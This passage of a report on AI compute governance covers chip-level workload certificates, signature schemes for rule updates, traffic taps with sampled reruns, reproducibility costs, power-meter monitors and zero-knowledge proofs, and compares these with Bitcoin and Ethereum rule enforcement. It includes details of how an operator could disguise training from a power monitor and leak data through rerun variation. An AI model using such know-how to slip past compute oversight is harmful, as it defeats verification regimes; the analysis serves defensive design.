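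The post raises most of the objections to its own proposal. Nobody has decided who would issue the certificates, and there is no reliable test of whether a model is safe. The post suggests certifying a model's integrity instead, so that chips would load only the original version a laboratory released. Integrity is much easier to check, since a hash of the weights would be enough, but this approach assumes the original was safe. It would also shut out researchers and hobbyists who modify models for harmless reasons, so the post considers limiting the requirement to the most powerful models. Nvidia also has little commercial reason to restrict what its customers can run.

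The website comparison is weak for the same reason. Encryption either meets a known standard or does not, but experts disagree about what makes a model safe. Petrie and colleagues consider a similar system in which authorities sign models as permanently acceptable. They warn that a model's dangers may become apparent only long after its release.

Petrie and Aarne write that even software in a TEE cannot stop an owner from using different software on the same machine. One reply recommends building the check into the chip, as Apple does to keep unapproved software off its phones, but it also passes on another commenter's view that Nvidia's security features have had much less testing than Apple's.

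### Who controls the rules

Somebody has to hold the keys, whether chips check workloads, licences or models. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, calls the key that signs licences "the locus of governance authority". A government that held that key alone could disable the data centres of a rival country, or of a company it disliked, by refusing to renew their licences. The power to write rules is less selective because a rule normally applies to everyone, but it can still target a type of chip that one country mainly uses.

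The main safeguard is to require several signatures. Suppose five states each hold a key and the chips accept an update only if four have signed it. The guarantee processor hashes the update, checks each signature against its list of authorised signers, ignores duplicates and installs the update once it has four valid signatures. No state can change the rules alone, and any two can block a change. But four states can impose a rule on the fifth, so Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to demand a veto. If every state has a veto, the rules can only be as strict as the state most willing to take risks will accept.

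To make owners install new rules, Aarne and Petrie would have each update expire after a period such as three months, at which point the chip locks. But a state with a veto could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign any updates. They propose letting a smaller group, perhaps a majority, extend the existing rules. For operating licences, a signature from any one of several states could be enough to keep a chip running, so it would stop only if all of them refused. Requiring several signatures to add a restriction protects users, but requiring all of them to keep chips running would make a shutdown easier.

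These arrangements mainly protect states from each other. A small company has no signature, so they don't protect it if all the signatories agree to restrict it. For such users, Petrie and colleagues propose permanent baseline rules that would allow computing on small clusters, and possibly some approved models, whatever happened to the licences. But if the baseline contained a mistake, nobody could force users to install a correction. Petrie and colleagues would also like to limit what future rules may contain, but think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Chips that only issue receipts avoid most of the problem, because they give governments no new way to switch anything off.

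### What exists in late 2026

Several components already exist separately. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. IBM and Private Machines sell tamper-responsive security devices with the highest US certification, but these protect small cryptographic processors, not AI chips. Consumer devices routinely reject updates that lack the manufacturer's signature. The forum proposal's author has built a proof of concept with AMD's confidential computing technology.

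The complete system is still a design. Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version. Their figures for the individual projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. They thought deployment could take two to four years if the system was easy to add to existing machines. If chipmakers had to build it into new chips, those chips could take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development. Their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027.

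Surveys from 2026 show little progress on chips that refuse work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes on-chip operation counters and hardware off-switches as still at the research stage, while most of the methods it considers ready for use involve monitoring or administrative penalties. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes the enforcement proposals as largely policy ideas that engineers could not yet build from. It also criticises them for offering only an on-off choice and for guarding against unauthorised people but not against a dangerous model running on an authorised chip.

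US legislation is moving towards reporting violations rather than blocking them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, so that illegal diversion can be verified. The department could choose periodic inspections, location signals or other methods. The quoted requirement does not include making chips stop working in the wrong country or check what they are computing.

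The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the House's annual defence bill included the act by 8 December, and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days.

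## Checking a data centre by recording and rerunning its work

Attestation requires trusting the chip's maker, and chips that block forbidden work mostly exist only as designs. A verifier can avoid both problems by using its own devices instead of features built into the AI chips. It attaches these devices to the cables into the data centre, keeps a fingerprint of everything that passes through, and later reruns a random sample of the work on other machines to check whether the results match.

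Much of the detailed design comes from Naci Cankaya. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for the recording device. Cankaya's working draft from the same year, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes a complete system that uses such devices. Both designs are meant for rival states that don't trust each other's chips or software.

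### From a cable to a rerun

Suppose a company serves a chatbot from a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. The check would work like this:

1. Recording. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, sits on every link between the chips and the outside world. It computes hashes of the traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. Declaration. The provider keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each group of hashes contains, such as the answer to a particular request.
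3. Challenge. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The provider has already committed to those records and can no longer change them.
4. Opening. The provider loads the original traffic into a separate group of computers inside its own data centre, together with the model and settings it says it used. The computers hash the traffic and compare the result with the verifier's copy.
5. Rerun. They run the same requests through the declared model and compare the answers with the recorded ones.
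6. Compliance. They check the rule itself, for example whether the model is on a list of tested models.
7. Result. The verifier learns that the records passed, or which hashes belong to suspicious ones.

If the provider cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the provider may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. The two sides would need to agree beforehand how to investigate such cases and how many faults to tolerate. The system overview does not specify that procedure.

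The rerun needs equipment that both sides can rely on, but neither has to trust the other's computers. The overview proposes at least three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the groups receive the same data, have no outside connections except the monitored links, and release a result only if they agree. Ordinary, untrusted AI chips can do the heavy calculations, because a small trusted device gives them the inputs but withholds the recorded answer so that they can't copy it.

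The recording device follows the same principle. An optical splitter, which is little more than two fused glass fibres, gives the provider a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier. The provider recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. The device also overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule.

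### What the recording device would need

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage for this example, assuming that each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second and that each token leaves in its own 200-byte message:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 40 billion bytes per second

That is about 1.26 × 10^18 bytes a year, which would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 per drive, they would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Sending several tokens in one message would greatly reduce this cost.

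Hashing at this speed also looks affordable. The traffic is 320 gigabits per second, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a reconfigurable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second. They have not built the device, only simulated it in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, some 8,000 times too slow for the example. Other researchers have built similar packet-cleaning devices for links of 100 gigabits per second, so the speed is probably achievable, but the security of the whole arrangement is untested.

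Even a perfect tap records only traffic that crosses the data centre's boundary. Cankaya and colleagues intend their device to stop a provider from exporting the results of undeclared work, but acknowledge that it does not directly prevent the work. The device also depends on guards, cameras and inspections to rule out any other connection. Training is harder to record than inference because most of its traffic stays inside the data centre. The verifier would need taps on the much faster internal networks, perhaps recording only random samples, and engineers are still testing whether splitters work at those speeds. Baker and colleagues say a main advantage of taps is that they could be added to existing chips, but expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

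### How many checks are enough

Rerunning all the work would take a large data centre of its own. A random sample is far cheaper, and a simple formula gives the chance that it includes at least one false record:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a share p of the records is false, each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a true record. The probability that all k checks land on true records is (1 − p)^k.

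Suppose the data centre answers 20 million requests in a day and secretly uses an untested model for 0.1% of them, or 20,000. The verifier checks 3,200:

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96

The verifier has a 96% chance of picking at least one of the false records. This assumes that every request left a record, that the verifier draws each record independently and at random, that rerunning a false record always reveals that it is false, and that the sample is a tiny part of the total. When the sample is that small a part, the total doesn't matter, so 3,200 checks would work just as well for 20 billion requests.

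Rarer violations are harder to find. If only 0.01% of the records are false, the chance of detection falls to 27% for one day, but rises to 96% if the violation and the checks continue for ten days. A single forbidden answer among 20 million has a 0.016% chance of being in the day's sample. Sampling therefore suits a rule against wide deployment of an untested model much better than a rule against giving even a single dangerous answer.

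The figures of 3,200 checks and 0.1% come from Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, which also estimates the cost. With a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and requests of 6,000 tokens, the reruns take:

2 × 10^11 × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 operations

One H200 at 40% utilisation could do this in under three hours. A verifier that trusts no AI chips could imitate them on ordinary processors. By Cankaya's figures, this would occupy about 30 processors all day if imitation makes the work ten times slower, though the slowdown could be greater. The estimate also assumes that the verifier selects the 3,200 requests as 50 batches of 64, which saves work but gives less assurance if false records tend to occur in the same batch.

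For short training jobs, the sample is no longer a tiny part of the total. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, use an exact formula for checking the steps of a fine-tuning job, in which a provider adapts an existing model for a customer. If 5 of 200 steps are false and the auditor checks 10 different ones, the chance of picking a false step is:

1 − (195/200 × 194/199 × … × 186/191) ≈ 22.8%

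### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

An AI chip splits long sums into many parts and adds them in parallel. The order of addition, which can affect the result, depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found that splitting a model across a different number of chips also changes the results. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model produces when two are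 almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

This variation creates a security problem as well as false alarms. If the verifier has to accept several answers as honest, the choice among them can carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that up to 40 megabits per second could leave a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips this way, far more than through any other channel they considered.

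### Tolerating the variation

Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that allows for small differences. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed, the starting number that determines the random choices in a model's answer. The verifier feeds the finished answer into its own copy of the model and works out which token that copy would have chosen at each position. Processing a finished answer is often three to five times faster than generating it, because the chip can handle all the tokens at once.

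In tests, over 98% of the tokens matched. Where they differed, the verifier measured how far the provider's token was from being the verifier's own choice, and averaged this over many tokens. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the original models from versions compressed to 4 bits per weight. A variant that also compares compressed records of the model's internal values needed only two tokens.

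The check becomes less sensitive when the verifier and the data centre use different hardware, because the verifier has to accept a wider range of results. With one model, Karvonen and colleagues struggled to detect a small change in the setting that controls how random the answers are. A switch to a very different model would be much easier to detect.

### Removing the variation

Providers can instead use software that always adds numbers in the same order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave identical results in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model but lowered throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the loss to about 34%.

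*LLM-42* (2026) reduces the slowdown from reproducibility by making only selected requests reproducible. That helps a customer who needs repeatable answers for some tasks, but a verifier who chooses what to check after the provider has answered would need every request to be reproducible. Even with every request reproducible, *LLM-42* was faster than SGLang's reproducible mode in all but one test.

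Cankaya argues that anyone who knows the exact conditions of most inference runs can already reproduce the results without special software. The provider has to record the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the model between chips, and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size changes constantly, and it is a single number. When Cankaya held these conditions fixed, repeated runs on standard software gave identical results, except for some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

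Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. In one test, it exactly reproduced 71 million intermediate values of a 4-billion-parameter model. A verifier could therefore rerun work without owning the same chips. Exact matching would also expose a false claim about the hardware or software, because using different hardware or software usually changes the last digits.

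Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, write that exact reproduction is rarely achievable in practice. The two positions are compatible because they assume different amounts of cooperation from the provider. A customer checking an outside company's answers usually doesn't know the batch size, so has to tolerate some variation. A regulator could require the provider to record the batch size. But Cankaya's evidence covers only Nvidia chips, and the imitation program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, the type that most frontier developers use.

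### Rerunning parts of a training run

Checking training by repeating parts of it predates these systems. Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. In their method, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, and the verifier repeats the stretches of training where the weights changed most. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 scheme included chips that log their own activity for later analysis.

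Later work found weaknesses in both proof-of-learning and on-chip logs. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that proof-of-learning gives only probabilistic assurance and could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a few pieces of training data can create. Baker and colleagues still see a use for proof-of-learning, but they list detecting data and code designed to fool a partial rerun as an open problem. Kimpson and colleagues object that on-chip logs require the verifier to trust hardware that the operator controls.

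In *ReplayAudit*, the provider saves the full state of the training job at intervals and seals its records before the auditor picks random steps to check. The auditor then reruns the work from the nearest saved state up to each chosen step. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers also tried concentrating the checks on steps with unusual readings, such as a sudden change in the model's error. This cut the time for a complete audit by 49% for one kind of altered training setting and by 67% for another. But steps in which the provider had skipped the update rarely looked unusual, and in one such case the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks. The auditor also has to see the model and the training data, which a frontier developer would allow only inside a secure facility.

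*OPEN-1B* shows what full reproducibility requires. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any step and get exactly the same result on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. They fixed the order of every sum and made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines. They also published all the data and copies of the model saved every 100 steps, so that many people can each check a small part of the run.

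The main objection is the cost. *DASH* (2026) found that reproducible training on the same hardware can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, and proposes better scheduling to recover part of the loss. The published figures vary widely:

| Source | Work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Inference, with the conditions recorded | Negligible |
| *LLM-42* | Inference, SGLang's reproducible mode | 24–36% less throughput |
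| *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | Inference, early fixed-order software | About 61.5% less throughput |
| *DASH* | Training, repeatable on the same hardware | Up to 37.9% less throughput |
| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning, repeatable on the same hardware | 13.2–77.4% overhead |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training, repeatable on different hardware | 3.3% utilisation on one server |

If a whole training run lost 37.9% of its throughput, the earlier example using 10,000 H200s would take about 470 days instead of 292. Few developers would accept that for verification alone. But *DASH* also reports that companies increasingly train reproducibly for their own reasons, in which case verification adds much less training time. A verifier with access to the same type of chip would not need the most demanding kind of reproducibility, which *OPEN-1B* uses. No one has yet published a test of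 these methods on a frontier training run.

### Power meters as a check on the total

Reruns can confirm the declared work, but not that the chips did nothing else. As with workload certificates, the verifier has to compare the verified work with the total work the chips did, which Baker and colleagues suggest estimating from power use or other physical measurements. To use power measurements, the verifier needs to predict how much power a given workload should draw on a given cluster, which they list as another open problem.

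*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a simpler comparison on one H200 chip. A probe clamped to the chip's power cable recorded the current while the chip was idle, reading prompts or generating answers. Software learned the current patterns of these permitted activities, without needing any recordings of AI training, and raised an alarm when the current looked different.

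Over a day of recordings, the monitor detected all 188 periods in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used a small model with 168 million parameters, and the operator did not adapt its methods to the monitor.

The monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings it learned from. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised alarms during almost all idle periods, so the mistake was obvious. Faulty recordings can also make the monitor miss training without raising any alarms, which is much more dangerous. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording, and should test the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training. Kimpson found that this test exposes some faulty recordings but not all.

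A meter on the whole building is easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter, which detected nearly all undisguised training, and calculate that it needs only two readings per second. Their best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. However, the meter works by detecting a regular rhythm, so it also flags other work with a similar rhythm.

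The system overview adds a memory check, in which the verifier fills a machine's spare memory with random data and asks for parts of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that had used the space for something else would have to fetch the data from elsewhere and would respond late. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes. Nobody has shown that a probe on the network can reliably tell one server's memory from another's.

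### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a jointly monitored rerun. The provider would prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights or the user's request. In the system overview, this is "plan B" because producing the proofs takes so much computing.

Karvonen and colleagues cite two systems. One, from 2025, takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. The other, zkLLM, needs 986 seconds of preparation and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. They also repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 23 days of preparation and 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens.

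That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. According to the system overview, however, zkLLM's 803 seconds covered a pass over 2,048 tokens on one Nvidia A100. A verifier that already has the finished answer can check all its tokens in one pass, so the proof would take about 13 minutes. That is still far too slow for every request, but not for a sample:

3,200 × 803 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 30 A100s running all day

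If the computation required keeps growing with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests, a model 100 times larger would need about 300 chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips could spare that many.

Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Xia and colleagues mention two systems, VeriLoRA and VFT, that cover a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by changing only a small set of added weights. For full training, zkLLM's speed gives a rough estimate. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, and one step of a large run may process 4 million tokens. If proving each operation took as long as it does for inference, proving a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model would take an A100 about 54 days. Proving 300 randomly chosen steps would take 100 A100s more than five months.

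Rounding is also a problem for both kinds of proof, because they work with whole numbers and don't automatically reproduce the last digits of an AI chip's results. A proof could include an imitation of the chip's rounding, like the one Cankaya wrote for ordinary processors, but the overview describes this as an open problem and does not estimate how much overhead it would add.

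## How blockchain nodes refuse what breaks a rule

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, grouped into blocks, and each computer in its network is a node. Thousands of nodes check everything because each check takes so little work, whereas a verifier has the resources to rerun only a sample of an AI data centre's work. Bitcoin, the first digital currency to use a blockchain, has no company in charge that could turn away an invalid payment, so the nodes themselves refuse to record it.

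### How Bitcoin rejects a block

Bitcoin's blocks come from miners, who compete to produce the next one. Each block goes through the same steps:

1. Collection. A miner gathers payments that users have sent to the network and adds a payment to itself, made up of newly created coins and the users' fees.
2. Work. The miner looks for a number that gives the block a hash below a certain target. It can only guess, so it needs an enormous number of attempts and a lot of electricity.
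3. Proposal. The miner sends the finished block to other nodes.
4. Checking. Each full node, meaning one that checks the whole record for itself, applies the same public rules. It confirms the miner's work by hashing the block once. It also verifies the signatures, makes sure that nobody has spent the same coins before, and checks that the miner hasn't paid itself too much.
5. Acceptance or rejection. If everything passes, the node adds the block to its copy of the record and forwards it. If anything fails, the node ignores the block, and honest miners continue from the last valid one.

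Bitcoin's developer guide, *Block Chain*, calls the rules nodes use to check blocks "consensus rules". Nodes that apply the same rules to the same blocks end up with the same record, so no one has to announce the result.

Suppose a miner pays itself 1,000 bitcoin instead of the amount the rules allow. As Antonopoulos explains in *Validating Blocks*, that one entry makes the whole block invalid, and the miner has wasted its electricity. The miner doesn't receive the normal reward either, because the reward exists only as an entry in the block the nodes rejected.

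Nodes also reject blocks that break a rule by honest mistake, and the rejection doesn't depend on who made the block or why it was wrong. In September 2023 Marathon Digital, one of the largest mining companies, produced a block with its transactions in the wrong order. According to BeInCrypto, other nodes rejected it.

This works because a block takes a lot of computation to produce but little to check. Two nodes with the same data and software get exactly the same result from the check, whereas reruns of AI work often differ slightly. Anyone can repeat the check, since the rules and all earlier transactions are public. A miner gains nothing by persuading or bribing a few nodes to accept a block that breaks a rule, because the others will still reject it.

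### The 2017 dispute over Bitcoin's rules

Nodes can also pressure miners by rejecting blocks. In 2017 many Bitcoin users wanted an upgrade called Segregated Witness (SegWit), which would let each block hold more transactions. Under the existing plan, it would take effect only if miners signaled support in 95% of recent blocks, so a small minority of miners could delay it.

Fry (2017), in *BIP 148*, proposed a way around miners who had not activated SegWit. From 1 August, nodes running Fry's software would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit, even if it was otherwise valid. Fry hoped miners would activate the upgrade before then.

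The threat depended on who ran the software. Miners have to sell coins to pay for electricity, and an exchange whose node rejects a block will not recognise the coins in it. If most exchanges and other businesses had adopted BIP 148, miners who ignored it would have earned coins that few people would buy. A few enthusiasts running it alone would have split off onto their own small chain. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Miners Miss the First BIP 148 "Deadline"* described the date as an "ultimatum" and warned of such a split.

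Developers disagreed about whether to take the risk. In *BIP 148 support* (2017), a discussion about adding the rule to Bitcoin's main software, one developer objected that there was clearly no "widespread consensus" for it. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *I do not support the BIP 148 UASF* conceded that the plan was not ideal but considered it the most practical option.

Miners eventually adopted a different proposal, BIP 91, which made signalling compulsory before the deadline, so blocks already met BIP 148's requirement when it took effect. Learn Bitcoin's *BIP 148 (UASF)* reports that supporters saw this as proof that nodes ultimately determine the rules. The organisers of SegWit2x, a separate agreement between companies and miners, credited their own deal instead. The timing fits both explanations. Because miners acted before the deadline, nobody learned how many businesses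 would have rejected their blocks.

### Optional refusal on Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments, also has consensus rules that every node enforces. But block producers can choose which valid transactions to include, and some responded to US sanctions by leaving out transactions that the rules allow.

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Many users deposit the same amount, and each later withdraws it to a new address, so outsiders can't easily tell which deposit a withdrawal belongs to. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Even its creators could not alter or remove the programs, and it was unclear whether the law required block producers to leave out transactions that used them.

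Ethereum still relied on miners at that point. The largest effect was at Ethermine, which controlled 22% of the network's mining power. It went from mining about 203 blocks a day that contained Tornado Cash transactions to 21, while the number mined by other large miners fell by 50–65%, partly because fewer people were using the service.

In September 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who deposit money for the right to take part. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) describes how the network randomly chooses one validator every 12 seconds to propose a block, and others attest that the block is valid. Specialised builders assemble the blocks for most proposers. Relays pass the builders' offers to the proposer, who sees the price but not the transactions. A builder can leave a transaction out, a relay can refuse to pass on a block that contains it, and a proposer can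 use only relays that refuse such blocks.

*Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) found that companies or validators that filtered for sanctions had a part in at least 46% of blocks in the two months after the change. The peer-reviewed version (2024) put the share at 56% or more as of February 2024. Counts based on relays alone fluctuated more. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* reports a peak of about 80% in November 2022, before relays that did not filter gained customers.

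A court ruling in August 2023 that upheld the sanctions clearly affected which transactions builders included. *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a New York Fed staff report by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), found that builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions towards the end of that month. The transactions still went through, nearly all of them via Titan Builder, which had made only 10.6% of blocks since it started that February.

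Some participants kept accepting the transactions, apparently not for the money. Blocks containing them paid 15–23% less in priority fees, which users add to get faster service. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) notes that the two largest proposers, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, accepted such blocks throughout the study. Brownworth and colleagues attribute this to conviction.

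*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay claiming to follow the sanctions had let some forbidden transactions through, although far fewer than other relays. One reason was outdated lists. OFAC added addresses to its sanctions list on 8 November 2022, but the Flashbots relay did not update its own list until two days later.

### How long a refusal lasts

If a share q of block producers refuses a transaction, and the network chooses each producer independently, the next block will include it with probability 1 − q. The expected wait, W, is one block plus, with probability q, the same wait again:

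W = 1 + qW

W = 1/(1 − q)

Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?* reports that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, used an example of this in August 2022. Even if 80% of validators refused, he said, a transaction would get in after five blocks. With a block every 12 seconds, the formula gives:

| Share refusing | Expected wait in blocks | Expected wait in time |
|---|---|---|
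| 0% | 1 | 12 seconds |
| 46% | 1.9 | 22 seconds |
| 56% | 2.3 | 27 seconds |
| 80% | 5 | 1 minute |
| 89% | 9.1 | 1 minute 49 seconds |
| 99% | 100 | 20 minutes |
| 100% | No limit | Never included |

The measured delays are about this long. In November 2022, Wahrstätter and colleagues found an average wait of 29.3 seconds for Tornado Cash transactions and 8.7 seconds for others that paid similar fees. The 20.6-second difference is about 1.7 blocks. If refusal caused all of it, the formula implies that about 63% of producers were refusing, between the minimum of 46% and the peak of 80%. This comparison is rough because individual waits varied widely. In *SoK*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured a smaller effect, with sanctioned transactions waiting about 68% longer than regular ones.

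The formula assumes that each block is independent of the others. That is reasonable for proposers, whom the network picks at random, but less so for builders, since one strong builder can win many blocks in a row. Some transactions also wait much longer than the average. With 80% refusing, about 1% would still be waiting after 20 blocks, or four minutes.

The delay hardly matters for most payments, but it can be as bad as a refusal when there is a deadline. An auction bid that has to arrive within five blocks has a 33% chance of missing the auction if 80% of producers refuse it.

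### After the sanctions ended

In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that OFAC had exceeded its authority, and on 21 March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list (Steptoe, *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*). *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) studied Tornado Cash on Ethereum and two other blockchains. It found that activity fell by more than 90% within a month of the sanctions, with no substantial rebound by June 2025.

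The sanctions therefore did far more by deterring users than by delaying transactions. Tornado Cash's main websites went offline, some exchanges blocked customers who had dealt with the service, and people feared legal trouble. The service also became less useful as users left, because a withdrawal is easier to trace when fewer depositors could have made it.

Filtering has declined but not disappeared. On 24 November 2026, the tracking site MEV Watch attributed about 16% of relay deliveries to relays that filter for sanctions. MEV Watch classifies relays by their policies and does not inspect the blocks, so the figure doesn't show whether any of these relays still leave out Tornado Cash transactions. OFAC's list also contains other Ethereum addresses that relays could filter.

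The block-building market has also changed. Titan, which had kept including Tornado Cash transactions, built 53% of the blocks MEV Watch counted in that day's figures. Beaverbuild, which rarely included them, built more blocks than anyone else between September 2022 and February 2024. It has closed its own builder and, according to The MEV Letter, now works on BuilderNet, a shared system meant to be neutral and "uncensorable".

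### Leaving out a transaction or rejecting the block

A rule that every checker enforces blocks an action, which Wahrstätter and colleagues call "strict censorship". If only some checkers follow a policy, it delays the action, which they call "weak censorship".

Ethereum's validators could have shut out Tornado Cash transactions entirely instead of only delaying them. In the day to 14 October 2022, relays that filtered out these transactions handled more than 51% of blocks. The transactions still got through because validators that left them out of their own blocks continued to attest to other validators' blocks that included them, as Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored* explained. If a majority had refused to attest to blocks containing the transactions, those blocks could not have joined the chain. Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of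 the blockchain company Gnosis, gave the same warning in Haig's *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*. Wahrstätter and colleagues later proved that no blockchain of this kind can guarantee that a transaction will be included if more than half of its validators refuse it.

The network was probably further from that point than the 51% suggests. Many validators used a filtering relay because it offered the best price, not because they supported the sanctions. *The Costs of Censorship* cites a count in which 74% of builders and 32% of relays were filtering, but only 7% of proposers. Boss and Bodó (2025) point out in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* that a validator can also lose part of its deposit for refusing to attest to a valid block. Brownworth and colleagues found no attempt by Ethereum's roughly 7,500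 nodes to reject such blocks. Rejecting them would have risked splitting the chain.

Part of the rule was easy to check, because any node can compare an address with a public list. But OFAC said that its list was not exhaustive, and no program can work out from the blockchain alone who controls every unlisted address. More importantly, the participants never agreed that the list should decide which blocks are valid, and node rejection requires that agreement as well as an exact check.

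### How far the comparison with AI holds

A node can compute from public data whether a Bitcoin payment is valid, but nobody can compute whether an AI model is safe, even with full access to its weights. A provider can instead check whether the model's hash is on a list of tested models. Somebody has to decide which models belong on that list, and the Tornado Cash case shows that such a list can be incomplete, out of date or, in the view of a court, unlawful.

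Secrecy is another obstacle, because developers will not publish their weights and training data for thousands of strangers to check. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Tornado Cash uses, are a partial solution. To withdraw money, a user supplies a proof of having made one of the deposits, and every node can verify it without learning which deposit it was. Proving that a particular model produced a particular answer is far more complex, and still too slow to do for every request.

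AI verifiers also can't repeat the work thousands of times. Every Ethereum node can process every transaction because each transaction is small. If 7,500 nodes each repeated the training run in the earlier example, which used 10,000 H200s for 292 days, they would need 75 million chips for the same period. AI verifiers have to rely on samples, signed hardware reports or proofs instead, and each requires assumptions that a Bitcoin node doesn't need.

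The comparison is weakest on what producers lose when their work is rejected. A rejected Bitcoin block is worthless because its reward depends on other people accepting it, but a trained model works whether or not anyone approves of it. Its developer can use it for research, run it privately or sell it to someone who doesn't care about the rule. Networks that pay only for AI work that passes a check can withhold payment, but they can't make the weights useless. To prevent a forbidden training run from producing a model, a provider has to refuse the run or stop it before it finishes.

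Refusal is more effective against deployment than against training. Serving a model to millions of people takes chips every day, so a provider can still cut off a model that it failed to stop during training. A developer that sells access also needs customers, much as a miner needs somebody to buy its coins. If large customers refused to use untested models, they could pressure developers in the way BIP 148's supporters hoped to pressure miners. Customer pressure would have little effect on a developer that wanted the model only for itself.

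Most refusals by compute providers would resemble Ethereum's filtering more than Bitcoin's consensus rules, because a provider's decision doesn't bind its competitors. If 80% of suitable providers refused a workload, a customer asking them at random would have to try an average of five to find one that accepted. Blocking the workload would require every provider with enough chips to refuse it, or nearly all powerful chips to enforce the rule themselves, as in Aarne and Petrie's third case for flexHEGs.

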